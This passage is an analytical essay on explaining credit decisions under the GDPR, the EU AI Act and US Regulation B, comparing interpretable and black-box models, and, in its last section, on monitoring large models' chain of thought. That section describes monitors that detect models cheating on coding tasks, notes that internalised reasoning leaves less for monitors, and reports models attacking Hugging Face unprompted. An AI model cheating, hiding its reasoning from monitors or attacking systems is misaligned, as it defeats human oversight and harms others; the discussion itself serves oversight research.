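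That standard is vague. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls for standardised measures of explainability and interpretability. Without such measures, the lender and its supplier can disagree about whether a model is "sufficiently transparent", and neither has a number to cite.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what a provider must document for the authorities, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. The provider must also document decisions about trade-offs in meeting the Act's technical requirements, which cover both accuracy and transparency, but doesn't have to explain a network's internal circuits. A provider that chose a neural network over a readable scoring table because the network predicted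 default slightly better would therefore have to record that choice. Annex IV doesn't limit how much transparency the provider may give up, but a supervisor can at least ask to see the comparison.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a refused applicant the right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer decides on the basis of the system's output, so it also covers a loan officer who considers the score before refusing someone. In that respect it is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. It is also less strict, because a lender could describe the "main elements" of a decision without saying how the model combined them.

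Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR's right does. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that the new right may have limited practical effect for this reason. The SCHUFA ruling extended the GDPR to many scores that humans act on, which leaves less for Article 86 to cover. BEUC wants official EU guidelines on how deployers should interpret Article 86, and argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" in the GDPR applies there too. Both laws use the word, but the CJEU was interpreting the GDPR's whole phrase, including "the logic involved", which Article 86 lacks.

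The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, did not change the wording of the three provisions but postponed the duties under Article 13 and Annex IV, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stated reasons were late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities. Small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger companies, may submit the technical documentation in a simplified form.

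Article 86 was not postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed to December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. An applicant who invokes Article 86 before then may be told that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk yet. A drafter can avoid this problem by bringing a right and the definitions it depends on into force on the same day.

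Older systems get a further exemption. If a lender's scoring model is in service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The European Parliament and Council worded this exemption so broadly that it seems to cover Article 86 as well. The exemption doesn't affect the GDPR, which will remain the more important law for many applicants.

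### The US duty to give specific reasons

US law is older and more concrete. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bars discrimination in lending, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The lender may include the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

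Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for its decision. The lender may not merely refer to its internal standards or say that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may therefore write "length of residence", although "you have lived at your address for only five months" would be more helpful.

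The Act doesn't ban any type of model by name. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that its algorithm is too complex to understand. A lender therefore can't lawfully use a model to refuse people credit if the lender can't state the model's reasons. Amodei's remark about mortgage lending describes this effect.

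In 2026 the duty still rests on the Act and Regulation B. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B concerned other matters, mainly how the law treats practices that appear neutral but disadvantage some groups. The guidance around the duty is less secure, since the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and can withdraw a circular without asking Congress. The regulation's wording is therefore a safer model than the circulars for anyone borrowing from US law.

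| Text | Who explains to whom | How specific | Does it rule out a type of model? | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Company that decides or scores, to the person, on request | Procedure and principles actually applied, and which data | No, but complexity is no excuse | Since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Enough to interpret the output; no measure given | Not expressly; a strict reading could exclude black boxes | Credit scoring: 2 December 2027 |
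| AI Act, Annex IV | Provider to authorities | General logic, design choices, trade-offs | No | Credit scoring: 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person, on request | The system's role and the decision's main elements | No | 2 August 2026, but high-risk classification starts in December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender to applicant | Principal reasons, from factors actually scored | Only where the lender can't state its reasons | In force |

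### One refusal, three letters

Suppose Eva applies for a loan from a lender in an EU country. She owes €14,000 and missed a card payment three months ago. To keep the arithmetic short, let the lender's model use only these two facts. D is the applicant's debt above €10,000, in thousands of euros, and the model estimates the risk of default in per cent:

no missed payment in the past 12 months: risk = 4 + 0.5 × D

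a missed payment in the past 12 months: risk = 10 + 1 × D

The lender approves applicants whose estimated risk is 12% or less. Eva's D is 4, so her risk is 10 + 4 = 14%, and the lender refuses her.

A first draft of the letter reads: "Your application did not reach the score we require." Regulation B forbids almost this exact wording. The draft would also fail in the EU, because Eva couldn't tell from it which of her data the lender used. Adding that the lender gives equal weight to all her data would repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake, and it would be untrue here. Enclosing the two formulas might be tolerable in this case, but a real network has thousands of weights or more, and the CJEU has ruled that sending someone such complex formulas doesn't count as an explanation.

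A second draft gives the reasons: "We refused your application because you missed a card payment in March and because you owe €14,000." This would satisfy Regulation B. Eva can check both facts. If her bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, she knows what to dispute.

The third draft adds a counterfactual: "If you had owed €12,000 or less, and everything else had been the same, we would have approved your application." With D at 2, her risk is 10 + 2 = 12%, so the statement is true. Because the letter also gives the reasons and offers review by a member of staff, it has a good chance of meeting the GDPR standard, though the CJEU left national courts to decide whether a counterfactual is enough in a given case.

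It is also true that if the missed payment had been more than a year old, Eva's risk would have been 4 + 2 = 6%, and the lender would have comfortably approved her. The lender chose which of the two counterfactuals to send. It may prefer to mention the debt, which customers are used to hearing about, and leave out a strict rule on missed payments that they might challenge. A drafter who allows counterfactuals should also require the main reasons, like those in the second letter, so that the lender can't hide an awkward rule.

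The phrase "everything else had been the same" also matters because a counterfactual describes a past decision, and the letter shouldn't read as a promise of later approval. If Eva pays off €2,000 from her savings, her score may not improve as expected under a fuller model that also counts savings. The lender may also have retrained its model by the time she reapplies.

### Why SHAP and LIME can give Eva different reasons

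Anyone can work out the reasons for a decision by hand if it was made with two formulas, but a lender that uses a neural network has to extract the reasons, usually with a feature-attribution method such as SHAP or LIME.

SHAP is named after the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. It starts from a reference applicant, say one who owes €10,000, has missed no payment and has a risk of 4%. It then changes the reference applicant's data to Eva's one item at a time, records how much the risk moves at each step, and averages over every possible order:

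debt first: 4% → 6% → 14%, so debt adds 2 points and the missed payment 8

missed payment first: 4% → 10% → 14%, so the missed payment adds 6 points and debt 4

average: debt (2 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3 points; missed payment (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7 points

The shares add up to the 10-point difference between Eva and the reference applicant. The order matters because the model penalizes debt more when the applicant has also missed a payment, and averaging splits that extra penalty between the two facts. A model with ten inputs has 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them. A faster, exact method exists for models built from decision trees. In practice, SHAP also averages over a group of reference applicants instead of using one.

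By this method, the missed payment is clearly the main reason for Eva's refusal.

LIME instead works from slightly altered copies of Eva's application. Suppose the copies have debts between €13,000 and €15,000 and a missed payment one to five months ago. In this range, each extra €1,000 of debt adds one point of risk, but the date of the missed payment makes no difference because any missed payment in the past year counts the same. LIME therefore gives the date no weight and reports debt as the only reason.

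Both results are calculated correctly. SHAP measures how Eva differs from a typical applicant, while LIME measures which small changes to her application would move the score. If some of LIME's copies of her application had shown missed payments more than 12 months old, LIME would have detected the rule. So the reason Eva receives can depend on a setting that a data scientist chose, perhaps without thinking of her letter.

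*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026), a proposal for monitoring explanations in working AI systems, cites research by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showing that LIME can also explain the same prediction differently each time it runs, because it generates its altered copies at random. A lender that reran LIME for an appeal might have to tell Eva that the reasons it gave her had changed.

SHAP's explanation depends heavily on the reference group. A lender might compare Eva with applicants who narrowly passed and who had also recently missed a payment, but owed only €12,000. Their risk is 12%, and SHAP would attribute the entire 2-point difference to debt and none to the missed payment. The commentary to Regulation B expressly allows lenders to select reasons by comparing an applicant with those who narrowly passed or with all applicants, and it allows other methods too. Two US lenders with identical models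 could therefore lawfully give Eva different reasons.

It is sensible to give lenders some freedom to choose the comparison, since no single one suits every purpose. Eva would probably find a comparison with applicants who narrowly passed more useful if she wants to reapply, and one with all applicants more useful if she suspects an unfair rule. But a lender may choose case by case, or choose the method that produces the least embarrassing letters. A rule can prevent much of this by requiring the lender to set and record its method and reference group in advance.

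A duty to explain can't easily prevent deliberate deception. Pathak cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that someone can build a biased model for which SHAP produces harmless-looking explanations. Teodorescu and colleagues describe the wider problem as "fairwashing", in which an explanation tool wrongly indicates that a model is unbiased. An auditor who suspects this should test the model directly instead of relying on its explanations.

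### True reasons for a wrong decision

Even if every method agreed, the letter would show only what the model did. Suppose Eva and thousands of other customers missed payments because their bank's systems failed for a day, and that these customers default no more often than anyone else. The lender's letter would be accurate, since Eva did miss a payment and the model did count it against her, but it wouldn't reveal that the rule is wrong. Eva could protest that the failure wasn't her fault, but to show that the model overestimates the risk of such customers, someone would have to compare its predictions with how they later repaid.

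In the US, the commentary to Regulation B requires a lender to give the actual reason for its decision, even if the applicant can't see what that reason has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary is right to require honesty, but a lender can comply fully while using a factor that predicts nothing.

Pathak unintentionally shows that a decision can be well explained and still wrong. TRACE scores each explanation on whether a few inputs account for most of the prediction, whether SHAP and LIME rank the inputs alike, and whether similar cases get similar explanations over time. All three are worth checking, but a mistaken refusal could score perfectly because none of them measures whether the decision was right.

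The paper applies the score to a bank's fraud detector, which handled 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. At that rate, the detector would misjudge about 770 transactions a day, and the explanation score would not identify them. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed that 23% of the detector's decisions lacked an explanation that met the chosen standard. These decisions were concentrated among transactions above $10,000.

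The case study is weak evidence of how common the problem is. It covers one system, and its numbers don't fit together well. The reported growth in unexplained decisions of 0.8 percentage points a week would add about 42 points in a year, far more than the 23% measured at the end. Pathak also states that Article 13 has applied since August 2026, although the amending regulation had postponed it. But the concentration in large transactions suggests that a supervisor who measures the quality of a lender's explanations should look at refusals separately, because a good average could mostly reflect approvals that nobody wants explained.

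Discrimination is even harder to detect from one letter. Eva learns that her debt and missed payment counted against her, but not whether the lender excuses the same missed payment in other applicants or whether the rule mostly excludes people from one ethnic group.

### What defenders of the duty reply

Defenders of the right say it was never meant to prove an error by itself. BEUC calls an explanation the minimum that consumers need to detect mistakes, recognise unfair practices and seek redress. It proposes that the applicant first obtain an explanation and then, if something looks wrong, complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. That authority can demand documents that the applicant will never see. Austria's social affairs ministry likewise says in a business manual (Sozialministerium, 2025) that people often need the explanation before they can claim compensation or go to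 court.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whom BEUC cites, makes this argument more precise by saying that what a person needs to see depends on the right they want to use. Eva needs to see the lender's data about her if she wants to correct an error, and to know which factors it used if she wants to object to discrimination. The second letter can't validate the model, but on this view it doesn't need to, because its purpose is to let her correct her file and decide whether to go further.

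BEUC adds that having to explain refusals deters companies from using criteria they would be ashamed to disclose. This deterrent effect is plausible and would protect even people who never ask for an explanation, but BEUC gives no measurements of it. If it exists, it should be strongest where the law prevents the company from choosing which of several true reasons to disclose.

This reply works well for errors that an applicant can recognise, but less well for bad rules that look reasonable. CK could see that her excellent score was inconsistent with a refusal over €10 a month, and her complaint led to a ruling that now binds every lender in the EU. Eva, however, has no reason to complain about a missed-payment rule that sounds like common sense, so the second step never begins.

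BEUC also wants explanations to help consumers discover whether a company used biased data or failed to validate its system. That is too much to ask of a letter to one person. A lender could include its validation results, but few applicants could judge them, and the letter would no longer be the short and intelligible explanation that the CJEU requires. BEUC itself warns that, without clear guidelines, the right may become "a purely formal obligation". More practically, it proposes that companies explain significant decisions without being asked, and that a company which thinks it owes no explanation must say why within a short deadline.

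A drafter could combine the most useful parts of these texts in a clause like this:

> A lender that refuses an application must, within 30 days and without being asked, tell the applicant in plain language the principal reasons for the refusal, the data about the applicant that each reason is based on, and at least one change in those data that would have led to approval. The reasons must be those that actually produced the decision. The lender must select them by a method it has recorded in advance and keep the records a supervisor needs to reproduce them.

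The deadline and the requirement to give the principal reasons come from US law, while the word "actually" and the counterfactual come from the CJEU. The last sentence provides the means of verification that CK's case left open, because a supervisor could rerun the lender's method on Eva's application and check whether the letter was true. To find out whether the missed-payment rule helps predict repayment, the supervisor would need a separate power to compare the lender's predictions with what borrowers later repaid.

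## Measuring what a simpler model costs in accuracy

A lender that can't faithfully explain its neural network can switch to a model that people can read, such as a scoring table. The switch may make predictions less accurate, depending on the data, and the lender can measure whether it does.

Officials have often assumed that simpler models are less accurate. Staff of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England wrote in the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019) that a model built to be simple will often predict less accurately, while explaining a complicated one afterwards takes extra work. They proposed aiming for "sufficient interpretability", the point where the demand for explanations meets what firms can supply at reasonable cost, and expected it to vary with the decision and with who is asking. But nobody can find that point without knowing how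 much accuracy a simpler model loses, and Rudin calls it a myth that it has to lose any. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are easy to interpret, like income or months since the last missed payment.

### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin ε of the best model's:

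Rashomon set = all models f for which error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

Suppose the lender's best model misjudges 10.0% of applicants and the lender sets ε at 0.2 percentage points. The set then contains every model that misjudges at most 10.2%. One might rely mainly on income and another mainly on payment history. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model short enough to print on an index card. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, also describes the trade-off in terms of this set, saying that an interpretability requirement reduces accuracy noticeably only if the set contains no interpretable model.

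Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that the set should often be large because of noise, or chance in the outcomes. Two applicants may have identical files, but one loses their job and defaults while the other repays. No model, however complicated, can tell them apart. Noise also makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so a complicated model that closely fits past loans does worse on new ones. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler family of models, and a larger share of that family is nearly as accurate as the best one in it. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, call this share the Rashomon ratio and report that it is often large for data on lending, health care and criminal justice.

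This makes an accurate simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one. The proof in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) depends on assumptions, chiefly that simple models can approximate the complicated ones well enough. The developer also has to find the model, which can take a lot of computing. Rudin writes the search as a problem of minimising a sum:

share of past cases misjudged + λ × number of rules in the model

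Here λ is the error the developer will accept to make the model one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, the model gains a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best rule list is hard in general, but a program from Rudin's group took less than a minute to find the best short one for predicting re-arrest in one Florida county. A supervisor could usefully ask a lender which λ it chose, because a high value can make a readable model look worse than it needs to.

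### What large comparisons have found

Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and her colleagues tested the claim on 90 tabular datasets. They compared black boxes (neural networks, random forests and support vector machines) with simple models (decision trees, rule lists and linear formulas of no more than seven elements). The best black box outperformed the best simple model on 69% of the datasets, usually by a small margin. It was much better on a few datasets and much worse on a few others. The black box's advantage tended to be larger where no straight line could separate the two outcomes and smaller where the data were noisy, as Rudin's theory predicts.

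Goethals's co-authors describe the result differently in INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, writing that almost 70% of the datasets allowed a simple model "without sacrificing accuracy". This is consistent with the study only if small losses are treated as no loss. Anyone citing the 70% in support of a rule should first decide how small a loss must be to be negligible.

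The study's design also favoured the black boxes. The researchers picked each side's winner by its score on the test data, and the black-box side had more entrants and so more chances to win by luck. The simple side had no additive models, which Rudin counts as simple and considers far more powerful than linear formulas. An additive model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the readings:

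score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(months since last missed payment) + …

Unlike a linear formula, the curve can show a loan officer that risk falls steeply with age until 30 and then levels off.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, included such a model, an explainable boosting machine, which also includes terms for some pairs of inputs. They trained ten types of model on a US health survey to identify which of 442,067 people had ever had a heart attack. They measured the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has had a heart attack than to a random person who hasn't, and decided before the test that a difference of less than 0.005 would not matter. In the main comparison, this probability was 0.8430 for the readable model and 0.8440 for the best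 black box. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to score about 88,000 people, while that black box took over 19 minutes.

This is good evidence about one survey but weaker evidence about a scoring table, because an explainable boosting machine with 37 inputs and extra terms for pairs of inputs doesn't fit on an index card. Someone can read each curve but would struggle to add up a whole score in their head.

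A lender also has to try several simple methods, because it cannot choose one from a ranking. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The explainable boosting machine and a method that searches for formulas were best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone will default, they found no stable ranking and no way to predict the best method from a dataset's characteristics. The methods that search hardest for a short model also took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

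The black boxes are improving too. Tabular foundation models are large networks pretrained on many tables, so they can make predictions on a new one without further training. According to *TabTune* (2025), they typically gain 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy over boosted trees, the strongest older black boxes for such data. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which covers only four datasets, reports a gain of typically under one point. On one of those datasets, the model TabICL did 1.7 points worse than boosted trees. TabICL was also the best black box in the heart study, where its lead was negligible. These results don't overturn Rudin's argument, but Goethals's comparison predates these models, and a lender can't assume a gap it measured in 2022 is still the same size.

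### Where the cost fell in kidney allocation

A readable model can do nearly as well as a more complex one on most cases and much worse on a few, and an average gap can hide this. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, found this pattern in the allocation of donated kidneys. In the United States, nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased donors never reach a patient. An organisation offers each kidney to patients in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates in the meantime. The organisation can place a kidney faster by departing from this order, but then it passes over people entitled to an earlier offer.

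The researchers estimated the probability p that a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set the cost of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order at 1, and the cost of needlessly taking an easy one out of it at 0.5:

expected cost of keeping to the order = 1 − p

expected cost of departing from it = 0.5 × p

The two are equal when p is 2/3, so the organisation should keep to the order above that value and depart from it below.

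Two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules drawn from a random forest, each decided a case only if its 99% confidence interval for p lay entirely on one side of 2/3. If one model decided and the other abstained, the decision stood. If both abstained or they disagreed, the case went to a black box, which represented a human reviewer. On 21,574 test kidneys, this system was right in 80.2% of cases and the black box alone in 81.5%. The average cost of the system's decisions was 9.1% higher than that of the black box's.

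| Who decided | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of readable models | Accuracy of black box on the same kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readable models, in agreement | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Decision tree only | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Rule set only | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5% | No decision | 70.4% |

About two-thirds of the extra loss in accuracy came from the 14.2% of kidneys that only one of the readable models was confident about. Sending those kidneys to the black box as well would have avoided most of the extra loss, and the readable models would still have decided almost four-fifths of all cases. A lender could do the same by letting a scoring table decide the clear applications and sending the doubtful ones to an experienced loan officer.

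The study doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost if black boxes were banned, because a black box handled the 6.5% of cases that the readable models left undecided. When the decision tree decided every case, it was right 78.8% of the time, 2.7 percentage points less often than the black box. Small percentage differences can also affect many kidneys. Of 2,738 kidneys that went to waste despite acceptable quality scores, the black box would have picked out 2,079 for faster placement and the readable system 1,920, or 159 fewer.

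### Images, speech and language

Simpler models do lose accuracy on images, audio and text. Rudin attributes this to the lack of noise in such data. A model of loan defaults soon reaches a limit because defaults depend partly on luck, but a larger network can keep reducing its error on photographs because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. These inputs are also hard to use in a simple model. A pixel, for example, means nothing by itself, and moving the chair slightly changes thousands of pixels. Noise-free data doesn't always produce an accuracy gap, however. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the counterexample of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well.

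Partial interpretability is possible even for images. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical sparrow. They are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the layers that turn pixels into features it can compare are as hard to follow as those in an ordinary network.

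No simple model can write software, so the coding agent has no simpler alternative to compare it with. Any loss from keeping the agent's written reasoning readable is a separate question. A lender that receives letters from applicants could use a simple model for part of the task. A language model could copy facts from each letter into a form, and after staff or the applicant checked the entries, the lender could apply a scoring table to the form. The copying would still be opaque, but anyone could spot a mistake by comparing the form with the letter.

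### Mistakes that create or hide a gap

The most common way to exaggerate how much accuracy a simpler model loses is to choose a weak one for the comparison. Rudin asks whether it is fair to compare CART, a 1984 method for building decision trees, with a deep network from 2018. CART picks one split at a time and never checks whether the finished tree is the best possible, whereas newer programs search for the best whole tree. The FCA and Bank of England staff reported that boosted trees predicted mortgage arrears more accurately than simple decision trees. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that boosted trees would have beaten a good additive model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one and then a more complex one, and measuring the gain at each step.

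A weak black-box model likewise hides an accuracy gap. In the heart study, one foundation model did slightly worse than the readable model, but it used samples of 10,000 people while the other models used the full training data. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the result to the sampling, not the type of model. A lender that prefers its scoring table for other reasons could easily leave the competing neural network badly tuned, so a supervisor should ask how much effort went into each model.

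Another danger is leakage, which occurs when the data include information available only after the outcome. Many published models using the same health survey score about 0.89, but their inputs include an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which often follow a heart attack. Without these two columns, every model in the study lost about 0.05, more than ten times the largest difference between any two models. A lender would make the same mistake by including the number of calls from its debt collectors in its data on past loans. Leakage can make all models look equally accurate, or create a gap in measured accuracy if the complicated models use the leaked data better.

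Developers sometimes change the data and the model at the same time. A bank employee interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) described a black-box model that helped a bank in Asia expand its credit card base by 40%. The model used new data, including how often customers logged in to the bank's app or used cash machines. The growth may have come from the new data rather than the type of model. The bank could have tested this by fitting an interpretable model to the same data.

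A simple model can also look poor because the developer tests how well it copies a black box instead of how well it predicts real outcomes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* explains that this test nearly always shows a loss because a black box's predictions contain no noise, so the reason for expecting an accurate simple model no longer applies. Training a simple model to copy a black box is harmless and may help. Goethals and her colleagues tested simple models on real outcomes, as a lender should, and found that those trained on a black box's predictions were on average slightly more accurate than those trained on real outcomes, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some of the noise.

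Finally, comparing models on a fixed dataset leaves out what people learn from reading a model. Rudin worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the engineers could read the models, they noticed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. By the end of the project, the most accurate models were short ones. This is one researcher's account of one project, but a lender can test whether its own data gives a similar result by letting its staff work with the readable model for a few weeks before the final comparison.

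### The lender's 600 extra errors

Suppose the lender avoids these mistakes and finds that its black box misjudges 10.0% of applicants and its best scoring table 10.6%. With 100,000 applicants a year:

black box: 100,000 × 10.0% = 10,000 errors

scoring table: 100,000 × 10.6% = 10,600 errors

The table makes 600 more errors, but it is still worth using if being able to read it lets reviewers prevent more than 600 equally serious errors.

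The lender should count only the errors that readability helps to prevent, not those the same reviewers would have caught with the black box and its explanations. If reviewers correct 900 of the table's errors but overturn 350 correct decisions, the net gain is 550, which isn't enough to close the gap. But reviewers can fix many errors at once. Suppose the table penalises everyone who missed a payment on the day their bank's systems failed, as happened to Eva in the earlier example. If someone reading the table notices this and the lender stops wrongly refusing 700 such applicants, that correction alone outweighs the gap.

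Errors also differ in cost. Suppose a loan that goes bad costs the lender £5,000 and turning away a good customer costs it £500 in lost profit. If the 600 extra errors are all bad loans, the lender loses £3 million. If they are all wrongful refusals, it loses £300,000, not counting the harm to the people refused. A rule that refers only to "accuracy" treats these two cases as equal.

The gap itself is an estimate. Suppose the lender tested both models on the same 5,000 past applications, and in 4% of them one model was right and the other wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly:

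0.6 points ± 1.96 × √(0.04 ÷ 5,000) = 0.6 ± 0.55 points

The true number of extra errors could therefore be anywhere from about 50 to 1,150. With 50,000 test applications, the range narrows to about 425 to 775. A lender could exploit a small test by reporting no significant difference when the test was too small to find one. Bin Tareaf and colleagues avoided this by fixing their margin in advance and requiring evidence that the readable model fell short by less than that. Even a large test leaves some doubt, because it can't include the applicants the lender refused.

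### When a less accurate model leads to better decisions

Fazelpour argues that even a real accuracy gap between two models doesn't determine which values must be sacrificed. Regulators often assume that choosing a readable but less accurate model means giving up correct decisions for openness, but Fazelpour gives three reasons why this may not follow.

A model may predict the wrong thing, because developers often can't measure what they care about and use a substitute. In a well-known American case, a model predicted patients' health spending as a substitute for their medical needs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because spending was a particularly unreliable guide for them. A more accurate prediction of spending would not have helped them. The kidney models have a similar weakness, because they learned from what doctors and patients accepted in the past. Pollack and colleagues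 had an AI agent check the 113 rules behind their system's decisions against the medical literature. The agent suggested considering the opposite action for eight of them, mostly because recent studies indicate that kidneys with a sudden injury can still do well after a transplant. No doctors have confirmed these suggestions. If they are right, a system that follows them will score worse against past decisions but treat patients better.

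Another reason is that when a model only advises a person, what matters is how accurately that person decides with its help. Hatherley and colleagues make a similar point about doctors.

The last reason is that a retrained model may be more accurate on average but make new errors in cases where staff had rightly learned to trust the old one. An update that behaves as staff expect may score lower in a test but still lead to better decisions, because staff can still judge when to rely on it.

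These are reasons to measure the decisions as well as the model, but they can also count against interpretability. Fazelpour cites research in which people lost trust in predictions when they learned that a simple decision tree had made them. Fazelpour shows that a less accurate model can lead to better decisions but doesn't estimate how often it will. If Rudin is right about lending, a drafter can require readable models with little loss of accuracy. If Rudin is wrong and only Fazelpour is right, the requirement makes the model somewhat less accurate, and its supporters have to show that people using the model make up for the loss.

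### How finance professionals weigh accuracy

Evite and colleagues asked 20 people who work with AI in finance to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain their rankings. Most worked for European institutions, and the researchers used the rankings only to prompt discussion, so the interviews show how practitioners reason but not how common each view is.

The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions. Some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding determined whether anyone would use a system, and one developer said that if they couldn't communicate what they were doing, "no one will consume it". Cost and speed usually came last, but either could end a project. One interviewee expected staff to go back to typing if a model took an hour to answer.

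Some banks may never compare the accuracy of readable and black-box models. Two interviewees from one bank said that European banking authorities don't allow black boxes such as neural networks in decision-making. A bank that believes this, correctly or not, has no reason to measure how much accuracy it loses by using a readable model. Elsewhere, a team may choose a black box because it assumes that readable models are less accurate. A rule requiring the comparison could correct both habits.

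Evite and colleagues recommend that regulators have firms document how they balance accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding for each audience. Rudin makes two more specific proposals. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are for the same task. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Anyone drafting the stricter rule would have to define "equally well", since 10.6% counts as equal to 10.0% under a margin of one percentage point but not under a margin of half a point. A supervisor could use the same margin as a numerical test of the FCA's "sufficient interpretability".

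## What it costs to keep a large model's reasoning readable

A lender can compare its neural network with a scoring table, but the company running the coding agent has no simple model to switch to. People can instead read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Developers have found ways to make a model do more of this reasoning internally, which can be cheaper but leaves less for a monitor to read.

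### Why models write their reasoning down

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a model with 100 layers can perform only about 100 sequential steps for each token, however hard the question. Finding out why a program crashes might take 300 steps, each depending on the one before. The model can't finish in one pass, but it can write down an interim result, such as "the date is empty when the file loads", read it back in at the first layer, and continue for another 100 steps. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares this to writing out the working for a hard maths problem, and credits it with most of the progress in AI reasoning over the previous two years.

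At first, users had to prompt models to think step by step. Developers now train models to do so by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good final answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this approach first produced convincing results in mid-2023. According to OpenAI, the training favours written reasoning that helps the model reach a rewarded answer, so the text tends to contain the model's actual working. OpenAI also says that its training doesn't penalise the model for anything in the chain of thought, which should leave little incentive to disguise it.

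OpenAI's December 2025 study tested how much a monitor can learn from the text, using 13 evaluations. In some, the researchers changed one thing in the model's environment and checked whether the monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, experts listed the few possible ways of solving a problem, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had used. The rest asked the monitor to predict something about the result, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the study, scores the monitor by multiplying two rates:

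score = share of runs with the behaviour that it flags × share of runs without it that it clears

A monitor's score is the share of cheating runs it flags multiplied by the share of honest runs it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating runs and clears 80% of the honest ones scores 0.72, and one that flags every run scores zero. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought scored much higher than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

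Models' written reasoning has also helped investigators after real incidents. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

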